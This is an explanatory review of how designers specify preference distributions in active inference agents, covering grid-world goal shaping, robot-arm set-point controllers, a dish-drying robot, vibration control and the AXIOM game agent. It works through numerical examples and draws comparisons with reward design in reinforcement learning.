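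Risk is a divergence equal to the average of −log P(s) over the tiles where the agent expects to be, minus the entropy of its predictions. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) calls the first term energy, and it is low when the agent prefers those tiles. A policy can therefore lower its risk either by leading to the goal or by leaving the agent uncertain about where it will end up.

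A toy calculation with the hard goal from the table shows how much this can matter. Suppose an unshaped agent knows exactly where one solving policy leads. It expects its first three moves to land on tiles with a preference of 0.01, and each adds −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats, to the risk. The last move takes it to tile 9, which has a preference of 0.92 and adds −ln 0.92, or 0.08 nats. The total risk is about 13.9 nats.

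If the agent has no idea where another policy leads, it gives each of the nine tiles a probability of one ninth at every step. The energy is 4.10 nats a step and the entropy is ln 9, or 2.20 nats, so the risk is 1.91 nats a step, or about 7.6 over four steps. The agent rates this unknown policy 6.3 nats better than the one that works. If nothing else entered the score, the softmax would make the unknown policy about 530 times as probable.

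The entropy accounts for the whole reversal. The unknown policy would score 16.4 nats on energy alone and lose to the known route. A policy that the agent knows will never reach tile 9 scores 18.4 nats, worse than either. The agent therefore ranks a known success above a known failure, but it underrates the success because that route spends three steps on tiles the agent does not prefer, and it overrates a policy whose consequences it can't predict.

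On this grid, every move has a fixed result, so a spread-out prediction reflects only the agent's ignorance. Trying the policy removes that ignorance and the advantage it gave the policy. Torresan and colleagues therefore describe risk as containing an implicit epistemic drive, which pushes the agent towards rarely tried policies in addition to the novelty term designed for that purpose. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) argues more generally that objectives that match a predicted future to a desired distribution produce exploration because they favour a broad range of possible futures. In some of the agents on the grid, the probability of the overrated policies declined from about episode 160, as expected if the agents were learning where those policies led.

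Goal shaping changes the comparison because a known route can now match the preferences at every step. Using the same illustrative distributions, and the route through tiles 2, 3, 6 and 9 for the shaped agents, the total risks in nats are:

| Form of the goal | Known route to tile 9 | Wholly uncertain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, unshaped | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Soft, unshaped | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Hard, shaped | 0.3 | 7.6 |
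| Soft, shaped | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The known route scores best only when the goals are both hard and shaped. In the experiment, too, F and G favoured the same policies only in that group. In the soft, shaped group, the risk of every policy settled between 2 and 4 nats, with no clear gap between policies that succeeded and those that failed. Torresan and colleagues point out that an agent whose moves have fixed results can't be spread over several tiles at once, so no policy whose results it can predict will match a soft preference exactly.

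The toy figures don't support their suggestion that unshaped agents overrate failing policies less when their goals are soft. The unknown policy's advantage is 6.8 nats with the soft goal, slightly more than the 6.3 with the hard one. Lowering the temperature eventually puts the known route ahead, but by then tile 9 holds about 98% of the probability and the goal is no longer soft. With a hard goal, the known route would also have the lower risk if the preference for each of the other tiles were below about one in seven million. The 10<sup>−16</sup> that Heins's code substitutes for zero is far below that. So whether an agent favors repeating a success can depend on how close to zero a designer sets the preferences for unwanted tiles.

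### How agents with the wrong favourite still reach the goal

The unshaped agents would have failed more often if they had always followed their most probable policy. Two parts of the design prevented this. First, F penalises policies with uncertain consequences, which offsets some of the advantage those policies have in risk, though not always enough. Second, for each move, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the policies in which that move comes next, and takes the move with the highest total.

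Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most probable policy begins with a move left, fails, and has a probability of 10%. Each of the six solving policies has 8%, and the other 249 policies share the rest equally. Three solving policies begin with a move right and three with a move down. Adding up the probabilities by first move gives about 34% each for right and down, about 21% for left and about 11% for up. The agent therefore starts with a correct move even though its most probable policy fails.

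The margin was thinner in the two unshaped agents that Torresan and colleagues plotted separately. Their probability of wrong moves rose and fell in cycles, and in some episodes a wrong move was slightly more probable than the right one. These mistakes account for the falls in the success rate, so the success rates measure the preference distribution and the choice rule together. An agent with the same preferences that always followed its single best policy would have made different mistakes, and perhaps learned from them sooner.

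### From a destination to a route

The four forms share a goal but give the agent very different amounts of help. A hard, unshaped goal specifies a destination, and the designer need not know how to get there. The agent has to discover what its moves do and which sequences end on tile 9. A soft, unshaped goal adds a ranking of every tile by its distance from the destination. The designer has to know the layout to write this ranking, which is useful only if shorter distances mean shorter journeys. A wall between tiles 6 and 9, for example, would make tile 6 rank higher than it should.

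With hard goals and shaping, the designer supplies the solution. The four distributions specify the tile the agent should occupy after each move, so the agent only has to learn which move leads from each tile to the next. Its perfect record from episode 8 shows that it learned those moves well, but is little evidence that it can find a route. Soft goals with shaping describe the same route but penalise small departures less. *IncentRL* (2026), a paper on adding preferences to reinforcement learning, states more generally that a preference distribution supplied by a designer "encodes additional task information".

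Shaping also rules out perfectly good solutions just because the designer didn't choose them. In the toy example, the route through tiles 2, 3, 6 and 9 has a risk of 0.3 nats. The route through 2, 5, 6 and 9 is just as short, but its risk is 4.9 nats because it misses one intermediate goal. The other four routes have risks of 9.4 or 13.9 nats, so the agent would rate each of them below a policy it knew nothing about.

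The designer wants the agent to visit tile 2 only because it lies on the way to tile 9. The agent's preferences leave out that reason and treat the visit as an end in itself, giving tile 2 the same 0.92 at its step that tile 9 has at the last step. If a wall sealed off tile 9, an agent that knew about the wall would still go to tiles 2, 3 and 6 on schedule, because those visits would still lower its risk.

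### Writing preferences as designing a reward

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution is effectively designing a reward function. They compare hard goals to rewards received only at the end of a task, soft goals to rewards received along the way, and goal shaping to reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. The comparison is mathematically natural because one can read a preference as an exponentiated reward, as *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) does.

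*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) treats the need for a human to design the reward as a problem for reinforcement learning, and credits active inference with avoiding "a separate reward-design layer" by placing preferences inside the generative model. This is a real difference in how an engineer organises the software, but someone still has to choose the nine probabilities, or nine for each move with goal shaping. On this grid, those choices separated agents that never failed after episode 8 from agents that kept failing in roughly a quarter of episodes.

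It is unclear how well the ranking of the four forms would carry over to harder tasks. Even on a five-by-five grid, the shortest journey between opposite corners takes eight moves, which gives the agent 65,536 policies to score, of which 70 succeed. The best-performing form requires the designer to write out a route, which is still possible on that grid but not in an environment too complex for anyone to know the route beforehand. The agents also had preferences over states they could see perfectly. Many larger active inference agents have preferences over observations instead, sometimes including a reward signal from the environment, and Torresan and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

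## Robots and machines with targets set by engineers

The joint of a robot arm can stand at any angle within its range, so an engineer can't list a probability for each angle, as a designer can for each tile of a grid. Instead, the engineer usually picks one target angle, called a set-point, and centres a bell curve on it. The simplest controllers of this kind lower the variational free energy of the present moment, partly by running the motors, without comparing policies or computing expected free energy. The agents on the grids used variational free energy mainly to interpret what they observed.

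### One joint in numbers

Pezzato, Ferrari and Hernández Corbato (2019), in *A Novel Adaptive Controller for Robot Manipulators Based on Active Inference*, built such a controller for an industrial arm. For a single joint, and ignoring velocities, the free energy it lowers is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\Pi_y (y-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pi_\mu(\mu_d-\mu)^2$$

Here y is the sensed angle, μ is the controller's belief about the angle, and μ<sub>d</sub> is the engineer's target. Each bracket is a prediction error. The two Π's are precisions, which set the weight of each error. A higher precision means a narrower bell curve.

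The controller lowers F in two ways at once. It moves the belief to a compromise between the sensor and the target:

$$\mu = \frac{\Pi_y\, y + \Pi_\mu\, \mu_d}{\Pi_y + \Pi_\mu}$$

The controller also changes the motor's torque at a rate proportional to Π<sub>y</sub>(μ − y), which turns the joint towards μ, its estimate of the joint's current angle.

Suppose the joint is at 0 radians, the target is 1 radian (about 57°) and the sensor has a precision of 1. The engineer can choose the precision of the prior, the bell curve around the target:

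| Precision of the prior | Nats lost by being 1 radian off target | Belief with the joint at 0 | Belief with the joint at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 49.5 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

At a precision of 1, the belief starts half a radian ahead of the joint, and this gap drives the motor. The gap has halved when the joint reaches 0.5 radians, and it closes only at the target. At a precision of 9, the gap starts at 0.9 radians, so the torque initially builds 1.8 times as fast, but the target is the same. At a precision of 0, the belief matches the sensor reading, so no gap opens and the joint stays still, although the program still stores the engineer's target.

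Raising the precision can make the joint overshoot the target. The gap determines how fast the torque changes, so torque that built up on the way is still there when the joint arrives. Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning*, using a simulated mass on a spring. They scaled the pull of the target by an adjustable factor, which has much the same effect as precision. With the control switched off, the belief stayed near the target at a factor of 8, even though the mass was somewhere else, and followed the mass at a factor of 0.1. With the control on, high factors made the mass overshoot and oscillate, while low ones made it slow to respond. Too high a precision also caused oscillation. Letting the controller adjust the factor during the movement reduced the problem.

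Baioumy and colleagues also showed that as the factor grows without limit, the belief becomes equal to the set-point and the controller becomes a proportional-integral controller, a standard device that responds to the present error and to the error accumulated so far. Cruise control in a car can work this way, and few people would say that the set speed matters to the cruise control. In this limiting case, calling the set-point a preference adds nothing to a description of the controller's behaviour.

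Short of that limit, the target also distorts the controller's estimate of where the arm is. At a precision of 9, the controller estimates that a joint that hasn't moved is at 0.9 radians. Heins's agents, by contrast, used their preferences to decide what to do, but not to work out where they were. In their survey *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents*, Lanillos, Meo and colleagues (2021) call this bias uncommon in control engineering and note that the estimate is inaccurate until the arm reaches its target. When one such controller learned how noisy its sensors were, it greatly overestimated the noise. The same number, μ, is both the estimate of the arm's position and the position the arm is made to match, so belief and desire are less cleanly separated than in the grid agents. The set-point itself still works like a desire, since no sensor reading changes it.

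The target can also be a picture. Lanillos and colleagues describe work in which a neural network learned to predict the camera image of an arm from its internal state. The engineer supplied an image of the arm in the desired pose, and the controller moved the arm to make the camera image more like it. On iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, researchers set targets in physical space or in the camera's view and converted them into joint movements. The robot reached for objects and followed them with its head.

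### A seven-joint arm with a water bottle

Pezzato and colleagues tested their controller on a Franka Emika Panda, an industrial arm with seven joints. The task was to pick up an object from one bin and place it in another. The program represented this task only as three poses, each a list of seven joint angles, and gave the arm a new one every six seconds. One pose was 1, 0.5, 0, −2, 0, 2.5 and 0 radians. The prior also specified that each joint's remaining distance to its target angle should shrink by about 63% every second.

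The comparison controller was a model reference adaptive controller, which keeps adjusting its own settings so that each joint moves like a chosen reference system. It has 17 settings per joint, or 119 for this arm. The active inference controller has six in total, however many joints there are.

The researchers tuned both controllers in simulation on a deliberately poor model of the arm, with box-shaped links and random 20% errors in their masses. Then they moved both to the real arm without retuning. The adaptive controller couldn't control the arm and immediately triggered a safety stop. The active inference controller completed the movements, with some jitter at first, mostly in the sixth joint.

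In a second test, Pezzato and colleagues retuned both controllers on the real arm, which meant resetting 63 parameters of the adaptive controller. The arm then lifted and placed a nearly empty water bottle of about 0.1 kg and a full one of about 0.7 kg. With the light bottle, the active inference controller reached its set-points faster and oscillated less. Both controllers adapted to the heavy bottle, and the active inference controller again placed it more smoothly. But it made a larger error when the gripper let go of the full bottle, because Pezzato and colleagues had left the arm to give way more easily when pushed.

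The transfer from simulation is the most convincing result, since only one of the two controllers worked. The size of the advantage after retuning is harder to judge, because the evidence is plotted movements without average errors and the same team tuned both controllers. The team also had no mathematical proof that its own controller is stable. The experiment supports active inference as a practical way to reach set-points, but reaching them well does not make the arm their source.

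### Who changes the target

In the bottle experiment, a clock changed the preferences in a sequence the researchers had written. A robot working among people needs more flexibility. Lanillos and colleagues describe a system, built by Pezzato and others, that combines active inference with behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a branching chart of which tasks a robot should attempt under which conditions. While the robot works, the tree sets which states it prefers, and active inference finds actions that bring those states about. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on real hardware, using two mobile robots with arms for shop tasks such as stocking an empty shelf. The robots could repeat or skip actions when the situation changed.

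Suppose the tree first sets a preference for holding a product and then one for having the product on the shelf. If a customer takes the product out of the gripper, the tree detects that the robot is no longer holding it and restores the first preference. The customer triggers this switch, but the programmer specified it in advance. The active inference part only chooses how to satisfy the current preference.

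This arrangement fits poorly with the idea that preferences, unlike rewards, belong to the agent. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, hold that an active inference agent would pursue its preferences whatever environment it is in. The shop robot would not, because its preferences change whenever the tree detects a relevant change in the shop.

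A person can also influence a robot's goal by moving. In a simulation by Ohata and Tani, reported in a survey by Lanillos and colleagues, a humanoid robot and a human partner imitated each other. Movement A could be followed by B or C with equal probability, so the robot sometimes expected B while its partner performed C. Whether the robot then followed its partner depended on a weight the researchers set for one term in its free energy, which penalises beliefs for departing from the robot's prior expectations. The robot switched to C when the weight was low and continued with B when it was high. Lanillos and colleagues describe these as weak and strong intentions, and link the strong kind to a stronger sense of agency.

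*Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the user set a robot's preferences. In its example, a robot washes dishes and then dries them. It can put a fragile jar on a rack, which is quick but risks a long fall, or dry it on the floor, which is slow but safe. A planner generates plans that complete the task, and active inference chooses among them using a bell curve over time and risk, which the user supplies before the robot starts work. A restaurant might centre the curve on fast, risky plans for a busy night and on slower, safer ones for a quiet night. Amorese and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones in benchmarks, and they demonstrated the dishwashing on a real robot.

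The width of the curve matters as much as its centre. An invented user might want drying to take 70 seconds at a risk of 4 units, with standard deviations of 20 seconds and 1 unit. If each plan's time and risk are certain, a rack plan of 60 seconds and 5 units scores 0.6 nats below the ideal and a floor plan of 120 seconds and 1 unit scores 7.6 nats below it, so the robot strongly favours the rack. If the user makes both standard deviations five times as large, the difference shrinks from 7 nats to 0.28, and the robot may try the floor to learn more. The ratio of the two widths also sets how the robot weighs time against risk. Here, missing the target time by 20 seconds counts as much as missing the target risk by one unit.

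A bell curve also penalises results that are better than the user asked for. A plan that took 30 seconds at a risk of 1 unit would beat both other plans, but it lies 6.5 nats below the ideal, so by preference alone the robot would still choose the rack. The planner prevents this by discarding any plan that another plan matches or beats on every objective and beats on at least one. The planner also enforces task completion and any safety rules written into the task as hard requirements, independently of the preference distribution.

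### Vibration against stiffness

The dishwashing user at least has to think about how time compares with risk. In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues, 2026), the formulas for the preferences determine how they trade off against each other. The simulated structures have sensors and adjustable parts, and each is coupled to an active inference agent. A fixed random network of 400 artificial neurons, called a reservoir, turns the sensor signals into patterns, which a clustering algorithm sorts into types. The agent uses these types to infer which conditions the structure is under.

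In the first simulation, the agent moves a 1 kg load along a metal beam whose supports keep changing. The designers assigned log-preferences of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the six possible levels of bending, from least to most, so the agent looks for the position that bends the beam most. Reversing the numbers would make the agent try to keep the beam straight. By the end of the simulation, the agent scored about 15% better than a version that didn't seek information.

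The second simulation has competing goals. An oscillating load shakes a frame made of two columns and a beam. The agent can multiply the stiffness of the columns, and separately that of the beam, by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. It should reduce vibration while using little stiffness. The log-preference is −(i − 1)<sup>1.3</sup> for vibration level i and −(j − 1)<sup>0.6</sup> for stiffness setting j, which gives these values in nats:

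| Steps above the lowest level | Vibration | Stiffness of columns or beam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −2.46 | −1.52 |
| 3 | −4.17 | −1.93 |
| 4 | −6.06 | −2.30 |
| 5 | −8.10 | – |

The agent adds the log-preferences for vibration, columns and beam. Torzoni and colleagues don't weight or normalise them further, which they say gives each quantity an implicit weight of 1. These equal weights still determine how the agent trades vibration against stiffness. If stiffening the columns from 0.8 to 0.9 would reduce vibration from level 2 to level 1, the agent would gain 1 nat for the lower vibration and lose 1 nat for the added stiffness, so its preferences wouldn't favour either choice. Doubling the weight on vibration would make it stiffen the columns.

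Other choices act as hidden weights. The designers divided vibration into six levels. With eleven levels and the same formula, the penalty for the worst vibration would be about 20 nats instead of 8.1, so vibration would count for far more relative to stiffness, even with the explicit weights unchanged. The exponent of 0.6 makes the penalty largest for the first step of stiffness and smaller for later steps. Setting both columns and beam to 1.0 gives a penalty of 3.03 nats, while setting one to 1.2 and the other to 0.8 gives 2.30. The agent learned to stiffen the columns and keep the beam flexible under sideways loads, and to do the opposite under vertical ones. This makes mechanical sense, as Torzoni and colleagues point out, but the exponent also rewards concentrating stiffness in one place.

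The paper measures success with another trade-off between vibration and stiffness. Its efficiency score multiplies the vibration level by the total stiffness, inverts the result and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. In the example where the preferences were tied, stiffening the columns would raise the score from about 0.44 to 0.93. Raising the stiffness of the columns and beam to 1.2 for the same reduction in vibration would still improve the score, to 0.62, but would leave the agent 3.6 nats worse off by its own preferences. The agent achieved the highest average score in 50 runs against three versions with parts removed, so the mismatch didn't ruin its performance. But the formulas for preferences and success weigh vibration against stiffness differently, and the paper gives no engineering argument for either exponent. A real structure would need one, because the people who pay for the stiffness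 may not be the ones who have to live with the vibration.

### What a body adds

A simulated agent that falls into a hole starts again on tile 1, but a real arm can drop a bottle, hit a person or damage its own gears. The preference distribution covers such an event only if an engineer has included something that represents it. Pezzato's arm had preferences about joint angles and how they change. If a full bottle had slipped and smashed, the sudden loss of weight would have briefly disturbed the joints, but the arm would then have reached its next pose with nothing in its hand and with free energy as low as after a successful delivery.

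The dishwashing robot has a preference about risk, which it measures by how high it carries the dishes. Height is a sensible proxy because a jar that falls further is more likely to break. But the measure doesn't include whether the jar breaks, so a jar that broke after a short drop would still count as a low-risk result.

In the vibrating frame, the designers defined the levels relative to what is normal under each type of load. One load is three times as heavy as the others, which in a structure that responds in proportion to its load produces nine times the mean squared vibration that the agent observes. Level 1 under the heavy load could therefore be a stronger vibration than level 6 under a light one, and the agent would still prefer level 1. Torzoni and colleagues acknowledge that this scaling makes their performance measure partly subjective. The scaling did no harm in the simulation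 because the simulated frame can't crack, but real metal fatigues according to the actual stress on it, regardless of what is normal for the load.

Some robots respond to damage to themselves. Lanillos and colleagues describe a simulated two-joint arm that detects faulty sensors by watching for unusually large prediction errors. When it finds a frozen joint sensor or a misaligned camera, it sets the precision of that sensor to zero and relies on the other, so the arm still reaches its set-point. The fault matters to the calculation only because it keeps the arm from reaching its target. The controller can also mistake a new set-point for a fault, because its beliefs are biased towards the set-point and changing it can produce prediction errors large enough to cause a false alarm.

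An engineer could also give a robot arm preferences about its own condition, such as keeping its motor cool, much as some simulated creatures have preferences about an internal need. Whether having something at stake would make those preferences the arm's own is a separate question. The motor's temperature would become another kind of observation with its own log-preferences, and the engineer would have to decide how much overheating to accept in order to deliver a bottle.

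## Game-playing agents that prefer a reward, compared with reinforcement learning

Many tasks include a number that measures how well an agent is doing, such as the score in a video game or the reward researchers define for a simulated robot. Designers of larger active inference agents usually treat this number as a reward the agent observes, and they make high reward the observation it prefers.

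Heins's gambler and the FrozenLake agent already preferred a reward, which the gambler observed as "Reward" and the FrozenLake agent as a positive score. On such small tasks, the designer could just as easily have written a preference for a lever or a tile. A game screen can show too many images for a designer to give each one a preference, so larger agents depend much more on preferring a reward. This preference also makes an active inference agent look a lot like a reinforcement learning agent.

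### An early agent with neural networks

Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, applied the framework to simulated bodies that move continuously, at a time when most active inference agents worked on small tasks with a handful of states. Their agent learns to predict how its body will move and what reward will follow, and the designers give it a preferred distribution over rewards. It scores each candidate sequence of actions π with a quantity they call the free energy of the expected future:

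$$\tilde F_\pi \approx \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}[Q(r|s,\theta,\pi)\,\|\,P(r|C)]\big]}_{\text{distance from preferred rewards}} - \underbrace{\text{IG}}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

Here r is the reward, s is the state of the body, and θ is the set of parameters of the agent's learned model. Lower values are better. The quantity differs from expected free energy, and Tschantz and colleagues left the comparison between the two to later work.

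To find a good sequence, the agent draws many at random, keeps the best, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. It then carries out only the first action and plans again. The researchers tried it on four kinds of task:

| Task | When reward arrives | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (rock a weak car up a hill) | Only at the goal | Versions seeking reward alone, or reward plus unpredictable movements | Best possible performance in one trial; the others failed on average |
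| Cup Catch (swing a ball into a cup) | Only at the goal | The same | All similar after about 20 episodes |
| Half Cheetah (run or flip with a two-legged body) | Throughout | Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method | Substantially more reward than soft actor-critic had after 100 episodes |
| Ant Maze (explore with a four-legged body) | Never | Random actions | Covered more of the maze in 35 episodes |

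Mountain Car gives the clearest result because the reward-seeking version differed from the full agent only in lacking the information gain. The reward-seeking version stayed in the region that random actions can reach, while the full agent searched almost the whole range of positions and speeds. The other wins are weaker evidence, because soft actor-critic learns without a model of the world and usually needs far more than 100 episodes, and almost any deliberate exploration should beat random movement in a maze.

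The experiments therefore support curiosity, but they provide little evidence about preferences. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that a distribution over rewards is more flexible than a plain number, since a designer could specify a preference for a middling reward over a high one. More reward was better in all three rewarded tasks, so they did not require this flexibility. The experiments also did not compare the preferred distribution with an ordinary sum of rewards plus the same information gain.

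### AXIOM

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a more recent agent of the same name, whose developers include Heins and Tschantz. It plays simple arcade games from the pixels on the screen, using four statistical models and no neural networks. The first model groups the pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The third holds a library of simple motions such as falling, sliding and bouncing. The fourth uses an object's position, what is near it and the agent's action to predict the object's next motion and the reward.

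AXIOM adds parts to each model when the existing parts fit new data poorly. Every 500 frames, it also looks for parts of the last model that it can merge. For example, if it has lost points several times when a ball reached the bottom of the screen, merging these events lets it predict that it will lose points whenever a ball gets there.

To choose an action, AXIOM imagines up to 512 sequences of 32 actions each and scores them as follows:

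$$\text{score} = \sum_{\tau} \gamma^{\tau}\big(\hat r_\tau + \lambda\,\text{IG}_\tau\big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the reward the agent predicts at step τ, and IG is how much it expects to learn about how the game works. The discount γ makes later steps count for less, and the designers choose the weight λ. The formal objective in *AXIOM* has the logarithm of a probability where this formula has the predicted reward. In practice, the game's points replace log preferences, and nobody writes out a preference distribution.

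The researchers compared AXIOM with two reinforcement learning agents. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without modelling the game, and DreamerV3 plans with a large neural network model of the game. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 steps, with ten runs per game. The table gives the average total reward and the standard deviation across runs. The last column shows the results for a version of AXIOM without the information gain.

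| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 |
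| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 |

AXIOM won by a wide margin in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. The paper claims that AXIOM did at least as well as BBF and DreamerV3 in every game, but its average was below both of theirs in Cross and Drive. The results also reflect how quickly the agents learn. In the games where BBF and DreamerV3 looked no better than random after 10,000 steps, the researchers confirmed that both improve with more practice.

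AXIOM's preferences come from the games' scoring rules, but its designers built their own knowledge of objects and how they move into its model of the world. Part of AXIOM's speed comes from this knowledge, and the paper lists these engineered assumptions as a limitation. When the designers set by hand how close two objects must be to affect each other, the average score rose in nine of the ten games.

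The information gain did not help much here. Removing it raised the average score in eight games, but the increase was clearly larger than the spread only in Cross and Drive. According to the paper, curiosity can lead AXIOM into informative situations where it loses points. Mountain Car gives no reward until the car reaches the top, so an agent has to explore to find any reward. The designers of AXIOM's games deliberately avoided that difficulty.

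### When preferring reward becomes maximising it

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* works out exactly when the two frameworks choose the same actions. It starts by turning a reward function R into a preference distribution over states:

$$C_\beta(s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta R(s')}}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule that gave the grid-world agent its soft goals, with reward in place of negative distance. β is the inverse temperature. The log preference is βR plus a constant, so each additional unit of reward raises it by β nats.

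AXIOM also has such a number, although its designers call it something else. Dividing every plan's score by λ leaves the ranking of plans unchanged and turns each bracket into the predicted reward divided by λ, plus the information gain. One point of reward is then worth 1/λ nats. With a λ of 0.1, for example, one point would outweigh any information gain of less than 10 nats. The version without information gain has a λ of zero, so even a tiny reward outweighs any amount of information.

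If the agent can see which state it is in, its expected free energy consists of risk alone, and the Boltzmann preferences turn it into

$$G = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R] - H[Q(s)] + \text{constant}$$

The agent therefore values both expected reward and the entropy of the states it expects to visit. Suppose one action certainly leads to a state worth 10, while another leads with equal probability to one of two other states, worth 10 and 9. The gamble has an expected reward of 9.5 and an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At a β of 1, the agent takes the gamble, because 9.5 + 0.69 is more than 10. At a β of 2, it takes the certain action, because 20 is more than 19 + 0.69. It switches at a β of about 1.39.

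As β grows without limit, the reward term outweighs the entropy, and the preference distribution puts all its probability on the states with the highest reward. In this limit, any sequence of actions that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. Entropy only affects the choice between equally rewarding sequences, where the agent picks the one that leaves the widest range of future states open.

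The standard scheme in active inference scores complete sequences of actions, each fixed in advance. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit, this scheme makes the best choice when the agent has one move to make, but not in general when it has more.

An invented example with two doors shows why. Behind door A is a room that is red or green with equal probability. In the red room, the left lever gives a reward of 10 and the right lever gives nothing. In the green room, the rewards are swapped. Behind door B, either lever gives 6. The fixed sequences "door A, then left" and "door A, then right" each have an expected reward of 5, so an agent with a large β goes through door B. But an agent that goes through door A sees the colour before choosing a lever, so it can get 10 every time.

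A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, fixes this by planning backwards. The agent works out its best last move for every possible situation, then the best move before that, and so on to the present. In the limit, this is backward induction, which mathematicians have used since Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess, and it gives the reward-maximising choice for any finite number of steps.

These results assume that the agent already knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding, and that it infers hidden states exactly. AXIOM learns its model as it plays, looks at only a sample of the possible plans, and scores fixed sequences of actions. So the proofs don't guarantee that it maximises reward, and it could make the wrong choice between the two doors. Planning again after each step wouldn't help, because by then it would already be behind door B.

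### Matching a ratio

At ordinary values of β, the two frameworks can lead to different actions even in a single choice. Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.8 to outcome A and 0.2 to outcome B, and the agent can set any odds for a lottery between them.

| Chance of A | Expected log preference | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
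| 50% | −0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Suppose an agent's preferences assign probability 0.8 to outcome A and 0.2 to outcome B. An agent that maximises expected log preference always chooses A, as a reinforcement learning agent would if its rewards were ln 0.8 and ln 0.2. Risk is the negative expected log preference minus the entropy of the outcomes. An agent that minimises risk chooses a lottery that gives A with 80% probability, because that matches its preferences exactly. It is also indifferent between always getting A and tossing a fair coin for A or B, since both have a risk of ln 1.25.

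Often no such lottery is available. If one action always produces A and another always produces B, their risks are 0.22 and 1.61 nats, and an agent that takes the action with the lower risk chooses A. But many active inference agents choose at random, with probabilities given by the softmax of −G. Here these are 0.8 and 0.2, so the agent picks B about one time in five. Each choice is independent, so a run of A's doesn't make B more likely.

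Matching the preferred probabilities is sensible when the designer wants a mixture, such as a music player that chooses familiar songs 80% of the time and new ones 20% of the time. It makes much less sense for a game, because a designer who gives winning a preference of 0.8 probably doesn't want the agent to lose a fifth of its matches. A larger β brings the agent closer to what the designer wants. Doubling it changes 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.94 and 0.06.

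Sajid and colleagues consider this difference between matching and maximising substantive, since they accept that a reward function and a log preference are numerically interchangeable. They also note that some reinforcement learning methods match a target distribution over states. The contrast is therefore between two objectives, and researchers in either tradition can use either one.

### How much curiosity is worth

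Most reinforcement learning agents explore by acting at random some of the time. Others receive a bonus, which *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* calls ad hoc, for visiting places they know little about. In active inference, the formula for choosing actions already includes the value of information. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) treats this as the main idea that reinforcement learning could borrow, and finds that active inference otherwise maps fairly directly onto existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

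Sajid and colleagues add that an active inference agent needs no separate setting to weigh curiosity against reward, although they acknowledge that the precision of its priors does a similar job. AXIOM does have such a setting, λ. Even without one, the designer decides how much curiosity counts, because the formula values each nat of information at one nat and the designer chooses how many nats a point or a fall is worth. The FrozenLake agent that avoided both unknown tiles, for example, would have had reason to explore them if its penalty for the hole had been slightly smaller.

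In reinforcement learning, a bonus for exploring is justified only if it eventually leads to more reward, whereas in active inference gaining information is itself part of the agent's goal. In the game Cross, AXIOM scored 61 points less than the version without information gain. By the standard of active inference this is not a fault, because AXIOM may have given up those points to learn about the game. Its designers nevertheless compare the two versions by their points, which is the standard of reinforcement learning.

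An agent that is curious about outcomes can also stay curious when it has nothing left to learn. In the lottery above, the entropy stays at 0.50 nats however often the agent plays, because the result is random. An agent with a small β could likewise keep giving up reward to watch a fair roulette wheel spin. On the nine-tile grid, by contrast, an untried policy lost its appeal once the agent knew where it led.

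### Where the reward belongs

According to Mazzaglia and colleagues, the reward in reinforcement learning is part of the environment, so every new environment has to supply its own reward signal. They argue that rewards in active inference are intrinsic to the agent and are states it aims to visit often.

AXIOM has the same built-in preference for points in all ten games, but each game sets which events earn them, so the preference alone does not determine what AXIOM should do. If a programmer changed Fruits so that each catch lost a point, AXIOM would learn to avoid what it used to catch, with no change to its own code. Reinforcement learning agents such as BBF also carry this preference from game to game.

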